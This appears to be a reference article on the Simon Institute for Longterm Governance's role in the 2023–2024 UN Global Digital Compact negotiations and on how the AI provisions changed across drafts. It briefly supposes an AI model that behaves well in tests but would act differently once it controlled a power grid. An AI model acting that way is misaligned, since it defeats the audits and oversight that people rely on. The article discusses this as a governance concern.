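# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Global Digital Compact negotiations

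## The Global Digital Compact, its negotiation and the Simon Institute

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence. United Nations member states adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, the broader agreement from the UN's Summit of the Future. The Compact has five objectives. The first four cover digital divides, the digital economy, safety and human rights online, and data governance. Under Objective 5, which covers AI governance, states agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on governing it.

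The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a think tank in Geneva concerned with risks from advanced AI, followed the negotiation from outside. It made a submission in 2023, responded to drafts in 2024 and trained diplomats in AI governance.

### Origin and legal weight

In 2020, on the UN's 75th anniversary, member states promised to improve digital cooperation. Secretary-General António Guterres followed up in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda* by proposing a compact that would set out common principles for an "open, free and secure" digital future. According to *Global Digital Compact*, a page by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, the idea goes back to a 2019 report by a panel on digital cooperation and a 2020 UN roadmap.

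Guterres gave his reasons in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). He wrote that private companies develop the new technologies and that governments lag behind because they lack the staff and money to compete for talent. As an example, he said it was now harder to bring a soft toy to market than an AI chatbot. He thought that countries, regions or industries acting alone could not close this gap. The UN already had a place to discuss such things, the Internet Governance Forum, where governments meet companies and civil society. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China, for Now* reports that the spread of AI and growing rivalry between states persuaded him that the forum was no longer enough. Still, AI was only one of eight topics in the brief. Much of the rest was about connecting the 2.7 billion people who were still offline, and anyone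 who came to the process mainly to talk about AI had to compete with that goal for attention.

The Compact is not legally binding. According to the library record of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), the Assembly adopted the whole package as resolution 79/1 without a vote. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states on a matter like this. States do not sign or ratify such a text, and no court can hold them to it. However, the Assembly can use a resolution to direct the UN itself, by founding a body, requesting a report or opening a further negotiation. A promise in the Compact to govern AI well therefore depends on each government's goodwill, but a decision to set up a panel starts a process with officials and deadlines. In May 2025, South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from an organisation of developing countries,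 reported considerable confusion about how the Compact relates to existing UN initiatives.

### From consultation to adoption

For negotiations like this, the President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, who chair the meetings and write the drafts. According to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page, the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden were appointed in October 2022, and those of Sweden and Zambia on 10 October 2023. The second pair, Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia, ran the drafting in 2024.

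The first pair of co-facilitators spent 2023 collecting views. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy took written submissions until 30 April. It asked for core principles that everyone should follow and for commitments by particular actors, according to the Royal Society (2023), Britain's academy of sciences, which published its own submission. Between March and June the co-facilitators also held thematic sessions, including one on AI and other emerging technologies on 25 May, the same month Guterres issued his brief. ChatGPT had been released about half a year earlier. In a letter introducing their issues paper, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2023), the co-facilitators admitted that in January they could not have foreseen how technology would seize the public imagination that year.

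Eneström and Milambo circulated an outline in February 2024, took comments on it until 8 March, and then began to issue full texts.

| Text | Date (2024) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | First reading by states, which ended on 3 May |
| Rev. 1 | 15 May | Second reading on 6 and 7 June |
| Rev. 2 | 26 June | Consultations among states from 1 to 3 July |
| Rev. 3 | 11 July | Silence procedure until 16 July; several delegations objected |
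| Rev. 4 | 27 August | Reportedly a second silence procedure |
| Final text | 6 September | Adoption on 22 September |

The co-facilitators told delegations in a letter that they aimed to circulate Rev. 2 before 20 June (United Nations, 2024), but Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) dates its release to 26 June. That left states a few days to study it before the July consultations.

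The co-facilitators tried to secure agreement on Rev. 3 through a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline. An objection reopens only the passages it concerns. The UN adopted the practice during the pandemic to speed up approvals, according to the DNS Research Federation, a research group that follows internet governance. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) is dated 11 July and headed "Draft Under Silence Procedure". States had until 3 p.m. on 16 July to object, a period that included a weekend.

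IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, confirms in *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue* (2024) that several delegations broke the silence by objecting. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) puts the number at more than ten. Surasky's blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), based partly on leaks, names the European Union, the G77 (the large bloc of developing countries), the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and others. If he is right, the objectors spoke for most of the UN's membership. He says they reopened internet governance, follow-up to the Compact, and the scheme for governing AI in paragraphs 49 to 56 of Rev. 3.

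States met on 19 August to discuss the contested passages, a date Veni (2024) had given colleagues in a note from New York. Rev. 4 followed on 27 August. The next day Alexander (2024) sent a copy to an internet governance mailing list and wrote that she understood it to be under a silence procedure too, though she did not know the deadline. It is unclear whether any state broke that second silence. States did break a separate silence procedure on the Pact for the Future, which ran from 27 August to 3 September, so mentions of broken silence from those days may refer to the Pact instead.

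The small number of later changes is better evidence. Justin Fair, a US State Department official, wrote in reply to Alexander's *Latest on GDC* (2024) that the co-facilitators had altered only two paragraphs of Rev. 4 before sending the text to the President of the General Assembly. Another member of the list said the changes weakened the language on internet shutdowns and replaced "abuse" with "exploitation". Somebody presumably asked for these changes, with or without a formal objection. Neither change affected the AI section, and Fair added that most delegations did not want to reopen the draft. The AI provisions were therefore probably settled by 27 August.

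The Pact seemed at risk once more at the opening of the Summit, when Russia proposed an amendment unrelated to AI. It stated that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summit of the Future* (2024) reports that the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, including China's. States then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus.

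### What an outside organisation can do

A think tank has no vote in this process and no part in the drafting, because only states are members of the UN and the Assembly had set up the Compact as an agreement between governments. The co-facilitators write the drafts, and they told delegations that Rev. 1 drew on comments from member states and observers (IISD, 2024). Observers are entities such as the Holy See, which the UN admits to its meetings without a vote. Everyone else is a "stakeholder", including companies, universities, engineers and campaign groups.

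Writing is the most open route for stakeholders. The 2023 consultation and the online form of March 2024 both invited submissions, and after that an organisation could still publish a commentary or send the co-facilitators a letter. A written submission is the easiest kind of influence to study because it leaves a dated public record of what its author wanted, though nobody in the negotiation has to answer it.

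Stakeholders could also speak, mostly at separate sessions. The co-facilitators heard states on 12 February 2024 and stakeholders on 13 February. Once drafting began, they invited all interested stakeholders to online meetings on 24 April, 21 May, 21 June and 22 August, each lasting an hour and a half or two hours. With so many potential speakers, an organisation could hope to speak for only a few minutes.

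The remaining way for outsiders to influence the text is to persuade diplomats privately, since diplomats can propose wording in the negotiations. Diplomats have reason to listen because many missions are small and few have anyone who knows much about AI. These conversations usually leave no public record.

Private contact became more important as the talks went on. The co-facilitators published the zero draft and the first two revisions, but did not officially publish Rev. 3. In ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July, groups that had worked on the Compact for two years complained that they had still not received the text on which states had just broken silence. Surasky wrote that non-governmental actors were now completely excluded from formal action, which slightly overstated the case, since there was a stakeholder meeting on 22 August.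 Leaked copies of Rev. 3 also circulated, and the Internet Governance Forum (2024) sent the co-facilitators detailed views on it on 19 August. But the silence procedure had narrowed what anyone could still change. In July, an organisation that wanted to change a sentence needed a government willing to object to it, or at least to the passage around it.

### The Simon Institute

Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer announced the institute in March 2021. They had met while studying international relations and in 2015 had founded a Geneva group of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They named the institute after Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist who studied how organisations make decisions and did pioneering work in AI. Its original purpose was to strengthen the UN system's capacity to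 deal with global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. This purpose reflected longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made now.

The founders preferred from the start to influence policy from the inside. In the discussion under their announcement, *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021), they cited research, mostly American, in which advocates' success correlated with their connections and knowledge of institutions but not with the size of a campaign's budget. When a reader objected that public campaigning had opened political opportunities on climate change and civil rights, they replied that policymakers under public pressure do whatever looks best at that moment. They argued that pressure therefore helps only once somebody has a worked-out proposal ready, and that longtermists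 did not have one.

A year later Seifert (2022), in *Update on the Simon Institute*, reported that the Secretary-General's office had asked the institute to contribute to *Our Common Agenda*. He counted 17 of that report's 69 proposals as directly relevant to longtermist goals. The institute planned to work on the agenda until after the Summit of the Future, then scheduled for September 2023, and then publish an evaluation of its engagement. He also wrote that the institute worked with subject experts instead of making policy recommendations itself, and that it dealt with risk in general to avoid looking partisan. One commenter doubted that the UN was the right place, since the United States and Russia had negotiated the New START arms treaty outside it.

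Both of those policies soon changed. In 2023 the institute narrowed its work to AI, according to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, a profile that reads much like the institute's own account of itself. The institute's submission on the Compact that year made its own recommendations. According to the profile, the institute also supports individual policy actors in private. Its public work on the Compact included a seven-page response to the zero draft, which SebastianSchmidt (2024) recommended to other effective altruists in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*.

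The institute had little money at first. According to Seifert, it asked EA Funds, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement, for about $600,000 in its first year and received $46,000. It also signed a grant agreement for 50,000 Swiss francs with the Swiss government. The EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* page records that in 2022 the institute received $820,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

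The largest grant on record, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, was $1,461,194 over two years. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. The grant was for general support, so the institute could spend it as it saw fit, and the figure does not show how much went to work on the Compact.

The Simon Institute's 2023 submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, uses several technical terms. A foundation model is a large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Developers do not write out its behaviour rule by rule, and the institute described the process as closer to growing a system than designing one. Alignment means getting an AI system to act in line with human values and intentions, and the "alignment problem" is that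 nobody can yet do this reliably. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model as it arrives at an answer. A third-party audit is an examination of an AI system by someone independent of the company that built it. Without good interpretability tools, an auditor can test how a model behaves but has little means of finding out why it behaves that way.

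## What the institute asked for and how it worked with delegations

### The 2023 submission

The institute's submission on the Compact is undated, but it was probably written between February and April 2023, because the institute reviewed what other organisations had sent in by 31 January and the consultation closed on 30 April.

In the six months before its submission, the institute held three workshops on "future-proofing the UN" with academics, national delegates, company staff, international civil servants and civil society groups. It reported that AI governance had emerged from them as an important subject for the Compact. One of the three was probably a January 2023 event listed by Digital Watch, where participants discussed forecasting, risks from biotechnology and AI, and technical standards as a way to bring national rules closer together. Forecasting and standards also appear in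 the submission.

The institute then read the other submissions and wrote one that it called "maximally complementary". SebastianSchmidt noted a year later that the consultation had drawn hundreds of contributions, including from China, Microsoft and private individuals. The institute may therefore have left out some proposals because others had already made them.

The institute added material on foundation models. It argued that these models gain new capabilities as developers use more computing power, that nobody can predict which capabilities will emerge, and that even the engineers do not know how a model reaches its conclusions. The institute's statement that developers grow the models "via human feedback" was imprecise. Models of that period learned most of their abilities by predicting huge amounts of text, and feedback mainly shaped how they used those abilities. The argument still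 holds, since neither kind of training gives developers a readable account of what a model has learned.

It asked for four principles in the Compact:

- Different AI risks have common causes and common remedies, so the Compact should promote reliable interpretability tools.
- Governance needs both expertise and democratic input. Companies and universities have almost all the technical knowledge and the UN has too little, but AI will affect everyone, so everyone should have a legitimate say.
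- Developers should be accountable for foundation models. A handful of large corporations build them, any single country struggles to regulate those corporations, and the models' opacity makes it hard to establish who is liable for harm.
- Governments should practise "risk-informed development", a framework from the UN Development Programme (UNDP) for taking risks into account in development plans. The institute added an idea from Oxford researchers, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

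### The argument that AI risks converge

Most of the submission's reasoning rests on the first principle. The institute listed harms that foundation models already threatened to cause: bias, surveillance, misinformation, privacy violations and inequality. It also cited experts' worry that larger models could undermine human control over critical infrastructure and manipulate people's minds. It attributed all these problems to a lack of accountability in development and a lack of interpretability tools. For example, suppose one model turns down loan applicants because of their ethnicity, and another behaves well in tests but would act differently once it controlled a power grid. An auditor who could see how the models reached their decisions might catch both problems.

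This was also a useful argument to make at the UN. The institute had reported in *Update on the Simon Institute* that talk of existential risk often put policymakers off. Some asked why they should focus on unlikely events when so much of what was already happening seemed dangerous. The submission does not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic". If both kinds of harm have the same remedies, a delegate can support those remedies without deciding which harm to focus on, and human rights groups and AI safety researchers can back the same paragraph. The institute had brought safety experts to Geneva to discuss where short-term and long-term risks overlap, and had met human rights organisations and a staff member of OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office.

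The argument explains the causes of some harms better than others. Bias and loss of control can both involve a model doing something its developers did not intend, and interpretability would help with that. But a government that tracks dissidents with AI may be using a model that works exactly as intended. Inequality depends heavily on who owns the technology and who can afford it. Accountability addresses more of these harms, but liability mostly applies after the damage is done, which is little help if control has been permanently lost. States could therefore do a good deal about present harms without much reducing the danger that most concerned the institute.

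### The four actions

The institute proposed a programme to build AI expertise within the UN. Scholarships would send experts from low- and middle-income countries to AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London. The UN Futures Lab, a foresight unit the UN was still planning, would hire people to forecast AI's opportunities and harms, as the research group Epoch does. Assemblies of citizens from around the world would supplement a UN board of AI experts. The institute meant this to combine expertise with democracy, but did not explain what would happen if the assemblies and the experts disagreed.

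It also wanted an international consensus on independent audits of advanced AI. Most AI auditing took place in the United States and Britain, so it suggested a forum to coordinate auditors across countries. The model was the Regulatory Cooperation Forum of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where experienced nuclear regulators help countries that are starting nuclear power programmes to build their own regulators. The institute did not propose inspections of AI companies, although people who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the agency's inspectors, who check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

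It expected companies to cooperate because they were eager to prove their trustworthiness before deploying advanced systems, and it called audits a win-win. This fits poorly with its point that these corporations are hard to regulate. A nuclear regulator can refuse a licence or shut a plant, but an AI auditor in 2023 usually needed the company's permission to examine its model. Companies with something to hide had the least reason to give that permission.

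The institute wanted governments and companies to report AI failures to common standards and share the reports publicly. It argued that openness builds trust and that countries can agree more easily on how AI goes wrong when they can look at actual cases. Low- and middle-income countries would get special attention because incidents there often go unreported. Its example of public sharing was the EU's planned AI database, which was a poor example because the EU designed it to register high-risk systems, while reports of serious incidents go to national authorities. The institute also wanted human rights bodies to take up whistleblowing rights for people who work on advanced AI. An incident register depends on companies reporting their own failures, so protecting employees who report them would bring in some of the cases that companies prefer to keep quiet.

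In the last action, the institute asked for bodies such as ISO and IEC, the main international organisations for technical standards, to promote safety standards. It wanted these to be "interoperable" but not uniform. Two countries could keep different rules that reflect their values, provided the rules worked together, for instance by each country accepting the other's test results. The institute thought this would prevent a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for developers by loosening their rules. Interoperability does not guarantee that, since two weak standards can be compatible. A minimum level of safety would, but states would have to agree on the level.

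The institute cited Anthropic's Constitutional AI as an example of what private companies could contribute to standards, and described it as a set of hard-coded rules. It is actually a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. The difference matters for a submission about alignment because hard-coded rules would be much more dependable than trained behaviour.

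All four actions suited a non-binding agreement. The UN could run the training programme itself, and the other three mainly needed the Compact to encourage cooperation. None would have created a regulator or limited what companies could build. More surprisingly, none would have required governments to fund interpretability research, although the institute's own summary described more investment in that research as the condition for reliably aligning foundation models.

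### The response to the zero draft

In 2024 the institute was able to comment on the compact's zero draft. According to Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact*, the co-facilitators planned to begin the first reading of the draft on 12 April and took written input until 18 April. The institute's seven-page response was out by 27 April, when SebastianSchmidt posted a summary of it. He called the summary imperfect, and it is only a few lines long, so the selection of points is partly his.

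He credited the draft with covering a substantial range of topics and making ambitious, precise commitments. In his view, it went beyond vague principles by proposing four new entities or mechanisms, and it also strengthened existing ones, which would help avoid overlap and fragmentation.

He then listed what the Compact still needed in order to become a promising "regime complex" for AI. Political scientists use this term for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, with none in overall charge.

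One gap was that the draft treated AI as a single technology. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as reading X-rays, while advanced AI can do many. If a text does not separate them, a safety rule strict enough for the most powerful models also burdens a crop-forecasting tool that a poor country would like to have, while a rule suited to that tool is too lenient for the powerful models. With the distinction, states could be cautious about advanced AI and still share the benefits of narrow AI.

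The draft also lacked red lines, meaning agreed thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable. The summary does not include any proposed thresholds or explain who would judge whether a system had crossed one. Red lines are hard to negotiate without those details, even though the general idea is easy to endorse.

Another complaint was that the draft did not acknowledge how much the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. Workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines label training data, and several developing countries mine minerals used in hardware. Recognising this would strengthen those countries' claim to a share of the benefits and a say in the rules.

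Finally, the draft did not address where and how the international community would make decisions about AI. This may be the most important of the four gaps, because the others depend on it. Somebody has to decide which systems count as advanced and where to draw a red line, and a body that only studies or discusses AI cannot do that.

Digital Watch writes that the institute responded to "various iterations of the text" during 2024, but does not identify the later drafts or describe what the institute wanted from them.

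### What changed between the two years

In 2023 the institute mostly asked for practical tools: audits, incident reports, standards and trained people. The points in Schmidt's summary are more political, since they concern limits, recognition and the power to decide. Red lines are the clearest addition. The summary doesn't mention interpretability, audits or whistleblowers, though the seven pages it summarizes may have covered them.

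In its 2023 text the institute could choose its own subject, while in April 2024 it was commenting on someone else's draft and naturally concentrated on what was wrong or missing. The new requests therefore do not prove that it had changed its mind about the old ones.

In 2023 the institute presented developing countries mainly as places that needed scholarships and better incident reporting, but a year later it presented them as contributors to the industry who deserved credit. The later argument was a better one to bring to the General Assembly, where developing countries are the majority.

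The institute's emphasis on AI risk also changed. In 2023 it stressed what different AI problems had in common, and in 2024 it wanted states to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI. The positions are compatible, because the first was about risks from foundation models and the second was about which systems need strict rules. But a delegate who had accepted the first would need some persuading that a biased narrow system belonged in a different category from a dangerous advanced one.

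### Courses and briefings for diplomats

The best-documented work with delegations is a one-day course in New York, held on 6 February 2024 and repeated the next day. UNITAR, the UN's training institute, hosted it with the Simon Institute and Costa Rica's mission to the UN (UNITAR, 2024). More than 60 people from dozens of countries attended. The stated aim was to help them take part in the negotiations on the Compact and the Pact for the Future.

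Maxime Stauffer, the institute's co-founder, and his colleague Belinda Cleeland taught much of the course. They began with a technical introduction to AI, then covered risks and opportunities and led exercises in which participants built scenarios of the future. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, who had written on international institutions for advanced AI, joined as a guest expert. The afternoon covered ways to govern AI, and a special adviser from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy took part in the final session. The course's conclusion was that the UN was at an early stage in governing AI and that the Compact was a significant opportunity to get further.

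The programme, UNITAR's *Training course on AI governance for UN missions in New York*, was aimed particularly at mission staff who worked on the Compact and required no prior knowledge. It was due to cover the difference between narrow, general and "super" AI and the functions a multilateral system for governing AI might have.

The course was well timed. States gave the co-facilitators their views on 12 February, less than a week later, and the zero draft was still almost two months away. Diplomats could use what they had learned before there was any wording to defend, when a new idea has the best chance of getting into a text.

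Digital Watch lists other work by the institute without giving dates: a three-part briefing series for missions in Geneva, a French version of the New York course, live demonstrations of AI, and briefings on computing power and benefit-sharing. Some of these may have taken place during the negotiations. If the Geneva series did, its effect on the Compact would have been indirect, because the missions in New York were negotiating the text. The institute's workshops on negotiating the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue came after the Compact had committed states to creating both.

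Digital Watch also gives no dates or recipients for the institute's private advice or for the talks and briefings it gave on request. The February course is therefore the only listed training for diplomats that clearly took place during the negotiations.

### Advocacy and neutral expertise

*International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, an invitation to a gathering in San Francisco after the Compact's adoption, says that diplomats and international organisations respect the institute for its "neutral facilitation" of processes such as the Compact. This description was written by the hosts or the institute itself, and the invitation quotes no diplomat in support.

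The same invitation that claims neutrality also sets out political aims. It argues that the West needs a two-pronged approach to "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check", that export controls help, and that better diplomacy would serve the US government's objectives. A Chinese diplomat would be unlikely to consider this neutral. However, the invitation was written later and for an American audience, so it is weak evidence of what the institute told delegations in early 2024.

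During the negotiations the institute could fairly claim to be neutral between countries, since its known requests did not favour any one country and it offered the New York course to missions generally. It was not neutral about policy, because it asked for particular provisions in 2023 and for more in April 2024. On the website of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages charitable giving, the Simon Institute describes itself both as a bridge between researchers and policymakers and as a contributor to multilateral policy processes.

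At the time of *Update on the Simon Institute*, the institute had tried to keep these roles apart by making no policy recommendations of its own. But it also wanted to "inculcate longtermism and existential risk reduction" in international institutions and build an alliance of supportive states, so even then it cared what policymakers concluded.

The February course and the April response overlap. According to UNITAR, the course emphasised that AI is a diverse technology and so needs different models of governance. In late April the institute objected that the zero draft treated AI as one technology. The course also covered the functions of a multilateral system, and the institute criticised the draft for not addressing decision-making. Diplomats who had attended were therefore better prepared to notice two of the gaps the institute later pointed out.

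This has an innocent explanation. The difference between narrow and more general AI is basic knowledge that any good course would cover, and anyone who knows enough to teach AI governance is likely to have opinions about it. Diplomats regularly hear from interested parties, and they could check what the institute wanted by reading its public submission. A small mission without an AI specialist was probably better off with this course than with none.

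But such a mission was also the least able to distinguish settled knowledge from the institute's own priorities. In early 2024, experts disagreed about how much attention superhuman AI deserved compared with harms that were already happening. A primer that gives superhuman AI a prominent place takes a position on that dispute, even if every statement in it is accurate. The guests did not fully correct for this. Google DeepMind builds the kind of model that the Compact might affect, and the envoy's office had worked on the Compact from the start. UNITAR names no speaker from a human rights group or from a government that doubted that the UN should have a role.

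Disclosure would have dealt with much of the problem. The institute had written in 2022 that it needed to frame its work differently for different audiences and to be open with all of them about doing so. For the New York course, that would have meant telling participants what the institute had asked for in its submission and who funded it. Neither UNITAR's programme nor its report mentions the submission or the funding, though the trainers may have mentioned them during the course.

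The same problem is worse in private advice. A diplomat who asks for help with a paragraph may want to know how to express their government's position, and an adviser with its own position can easily bias the answer. The diplomat has to notice the bias alone, whereas in a course with 60 people somebody from another mission might object.

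## The AI provisions from the first draft to the bodies they created

In the zero draft of 1 April 2024, the co-facilitators proposed a new scientific panel, global dialogue and fund for AI. States accepted the panel and the dialogue in a looser form and reduced the fund to a request for financing ideas.

| Text | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Reports every six months; early warning when necessary | Annual, with outside experts and government AI safety institutes | Target of $100 million at launch in 2025 |
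| Rev. 1 | Reports at no set interval; contributes to "mitigation measures" | Annual contact group of officials responsible for AI safety and governance | Initial amount of $100 million |
| Rev. 2 | Annual reports; no common methodologies | Annual dialogue of member states | No amount |
| Rev. 3 | Assessments, with no reporting interval | Governments and all stakeholders, in the margins of existing UN meetings | No fund; Secretary-General to develop financing options |
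| Adopted text | No reporting interval | In the margins of existing UN meetings | Request for voluntary financing options |

### What states thought of the zero draft

States gave their first reactions on 5 April. Digital Watch published a machine-generated transcript of that meeting, which is accurate enough to show who wanted what but not always their exact words.

Most of the doubts were about new institutions. The United States wanted rigorous analysis before the UN took on any role in governing AI, and preferred to support existing bodies. Britain asked for more detail and discussion before states set up permanent structures such as the Panel and the dialogue. Switzerland wanted a study of the gaps in existing AI governance first. Canada was deeply concerned about the number of new bodies and funds and the contributions they would need, and Japan pointed out that the UN was short of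 cash.

The G77 and China, speaking through Uganda, were more supportive. They wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and called the proposals a good basis. But like the rich countries, they wanted the plans trimmed. They said states should consider new bodies only where these filled a gap or reinforced existing arrangements, citing the UN's cash shortage. Singapore, which also spoke for a group of small states, warned delegations on its own behalf against diluting the text.

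Timing was another difficulty, because an expert group appointed by Guterres, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, was due to report later in 2024, and Australia, Canada and others did not want to pre-empt it. According to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), written by the internet policy scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter, the group's final report leaked on 2 July and reportedly recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund. States waiting for the group's advice could now see that it supported all three ideas, but the fund was dropped from the draft nine days later.

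Costa Rica welcomed the Panel, the dialogue and the fund, but asked where anyone would make the decisions that the Panel and the dialogue were supposed to inform. The Simon Institute pointed to the same gap later that month, and no later draft filled it.

### The Scientific Panel

The zero draft gave the Panel its most demanding mandate, which was to assess AI's risks and opportunities, report every six months and give early warning when necessary. If a new model turned out to help amateurs make a pathogen, for example, the Panel could have issued a warning before its next report. The Panel would also have supported common methods for assessing AI and shared definitions and taxonomies, so that "high risk" might mean the same thing in different countries' assessments.

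Rev. 1 no longer included the early warning or the six-month interval. No speaker on 5 April had objected to either. A state may have objected during the first reading or in writing, but the reason for the removal is not public.

Rev. 1 was more ambitious in other ways. The Panel would now cover emerging technologies in general and help develop "mitigation measures" for the risks it found. The idea, which was dropped after six weeks, would have brought the Panel closer to advising governments on what to do.

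In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators again limited the Panel to AI, asked for balanced geographic representation and had the Panel report annually. They removed the mitigation measures, along with the common methods, definitions and taxonomies. Instead, the Panel would identify knowledge gaps and emerging opportunities and challenges.

Two statements made in April probably explain part of this. Britain doubted that pursuing common definitions and standards through the UN was the best use of states' energy, and the European Union said that other organisations were already far ahead on defining AI, assessing its risks and reporting incidents. But the co-facilitators kept the definitions in Rev. 1 after hearing both statements, so somebody probably pressed the point again in May or June. The April statements don't explain why the mitigation measures were dropped, since nobody had yet proposed them.

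Rev. 3 no longer mentioned reports. The Panel would "promote scientific understanding" through assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities, and would draw on existing national, regional and international work. The co-facilitators could be vague because every draft left the Panel's detailed terms of reference to a separate negotiation in the General Assembly's next session, so a state that disliked annual reports could accept the Panel in 2024 and still argue about its workload in 2025.

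### The Global Dialogue

Every draft changed the dialogue's membership. The zero draft listed experts from civil society, universities, the technical community and companies, and representatives of government AI safety institutes "or other equivalent offices". These institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In April 2024 only a handful of countries, including Britain and the United States, had one, so most governments had no obvious person to send.

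The participants would have discussed how to make different countries' safety frameworks work together and promoted standards on "non-military AI safety" that had emerged from the AI safety summits, which Britain began in 2023. This was the drafts' closest link between the UN process and the governments already testing advanced models.

Rev. 1 replaced the dialogue with an International Contact Group on AI Governance, in which government experts responsible for AI safety and governance would meet once a year to exchange good practices on safety, which had also been the dialogue's subject. Outsiders would support the group's work through other events, such as the AI for Good Summit, an annual conference run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology.

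In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators returned to a global dialogue but made it a meeting of member states, with input from others. They changed its subject to "AI governance" and removed the references to safety frameworks and safety practices from the paragraph. The new membership may be a response to the G77, which had asked for equal participation by all countries. A meeting of member states provides that more plainly than a meeting of safety officials does. The G77's request doesn't explain why safety was also dropped from the agenda, because countries without a safety institute could still have discussed it.

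Rev. 3 again included non-governmental participants alongside governments, which suited Britain, Japan and other states that had argued for involving companies, researchers and civil society. The co-facilitators removed the word "annual" and specified that the dialogue would take place in the margins of existing UN meetings. Holding it there saves money and avoids creating a new institution, as many states had wanted, but it also means the meeting is short and often competes with the main event for ministers' time.

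### The fund

The zero draft's Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies was meant for development. It would pay for training, for good data sets and for the computing power to apply existing AI models to local data. The Secretary-General would run it, and governments, companies and philanthropists would contribute voluntarily. The target of $100 million was small by the standards of AI companies, but people could have measured the UN's progress against it.

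The co-facilitators kept the $100 million in Rev. 1 and removed it in Rev. 2, where they asked the Secretary-General to establish the fund, consult possible contributors and report within 12 months. They dropped the fund itself in Rev. 3, under which the Secretary-General would only develop "innovative financing options" for the General Assembly to consider. They also now sought investment particularly from the private sector and philanthropy.

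Canada's worry about new contributions and Britain's demand for compelling evidence that new funds were necessary point in this direction. Costa Rica had welcomed the fund, and the French-speaking countries had proposed a second one against digital illiteracy. The order of events fits a compromise in which reluctant donors got the figure removed first and then the commitment, although no published record shows who asked for either change.

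The United Nations' tracking page, *Objective 5.9*, quotes the adopted wording, which is slightly different again. States "request" the financing options instead of inviting them, but the options must be voluntary and take into account the advisory body's recommendation of a global fund on AI. Supporters of the fund therefore got it mentioned in the text again, but without a commitment to create it.

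### Safety language

In its general commitments on AI, the zero draft called for effective international governance to promote "scientific consensus" and support harmonised norms, safety standards and risk management. Rev. 1 turned this into a list of things states "will" do, but replaced harmonised norms with compatible approaches and interoperable norms.

Rev. 2 replaced "scientific consensus" with "scientific understanding", a change no state had asked for on 5 April. Consensus is harder to reach, but it is more useful politically, because a government has trouble dismissing a panel whose scientists agree that a class of models is dangerous. A panel can improve understanding just by setting out where its scientists disagree. The change could also reflect honest doubt, because experts in 2024 disagreed about how severe many AI risks were.

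The larger loss came in Rev. 3. Until then, the draft would have committed states to supporting interoperable safety standards and risk management. In Rev. 3, they would instead support compatible approaches "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", which a government can do without adopting anyone else's practices. Canada had asked in April what the references to AI safety and standards meant, and Britain had been sceptical of UN work on standards, but neither had asked for this wording.

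In a separate paragraph under Objective 5 of Rev. 3, states still called on standards organisations to develop AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. That work moved from governments to technical bodies, whose standards are usually voluntary unless a government writes them into law.

An earlier, smaller change attracted less notice. The zero draft's general principles described safe and trustworthy AI systems as "explainable", but the word is missing from the corresponding principle in Rev. 1. The acknowledgement that new technologies bring risks to humanity, some still unknown, also moved from the AI section to the opening of the Compact.

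Rev. 2 added a commitment to "robust human oversight" of AI systems, alongside transparency and accountability, and the commitment remained in the adopted text. Rev. 1 had already mentioned human oversight among the principles for all digital technology, but Rev. 2 applied it to AI specifically. The Compact does not explain what makes oversight robust, so a government might claim to meet the commitment by having a person approve an AI system's decisions without time to examine them.

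A change is easier to trace when a state proposed specific wording. The EU asked in April for a balanced and risk-based approach to AI, and Rev. 1 opened its AI section with almost that phrase. The EU also wanted AI systems that "advance, protect, and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity", and the French-speaking countries wanted attention to languages throughout a system's life cycle. Rev. 2 added a paragraph combining the two requests. No comparable evidence links a named state to the removal of early warning or of the commitment on safety standards.

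### After the silence broke

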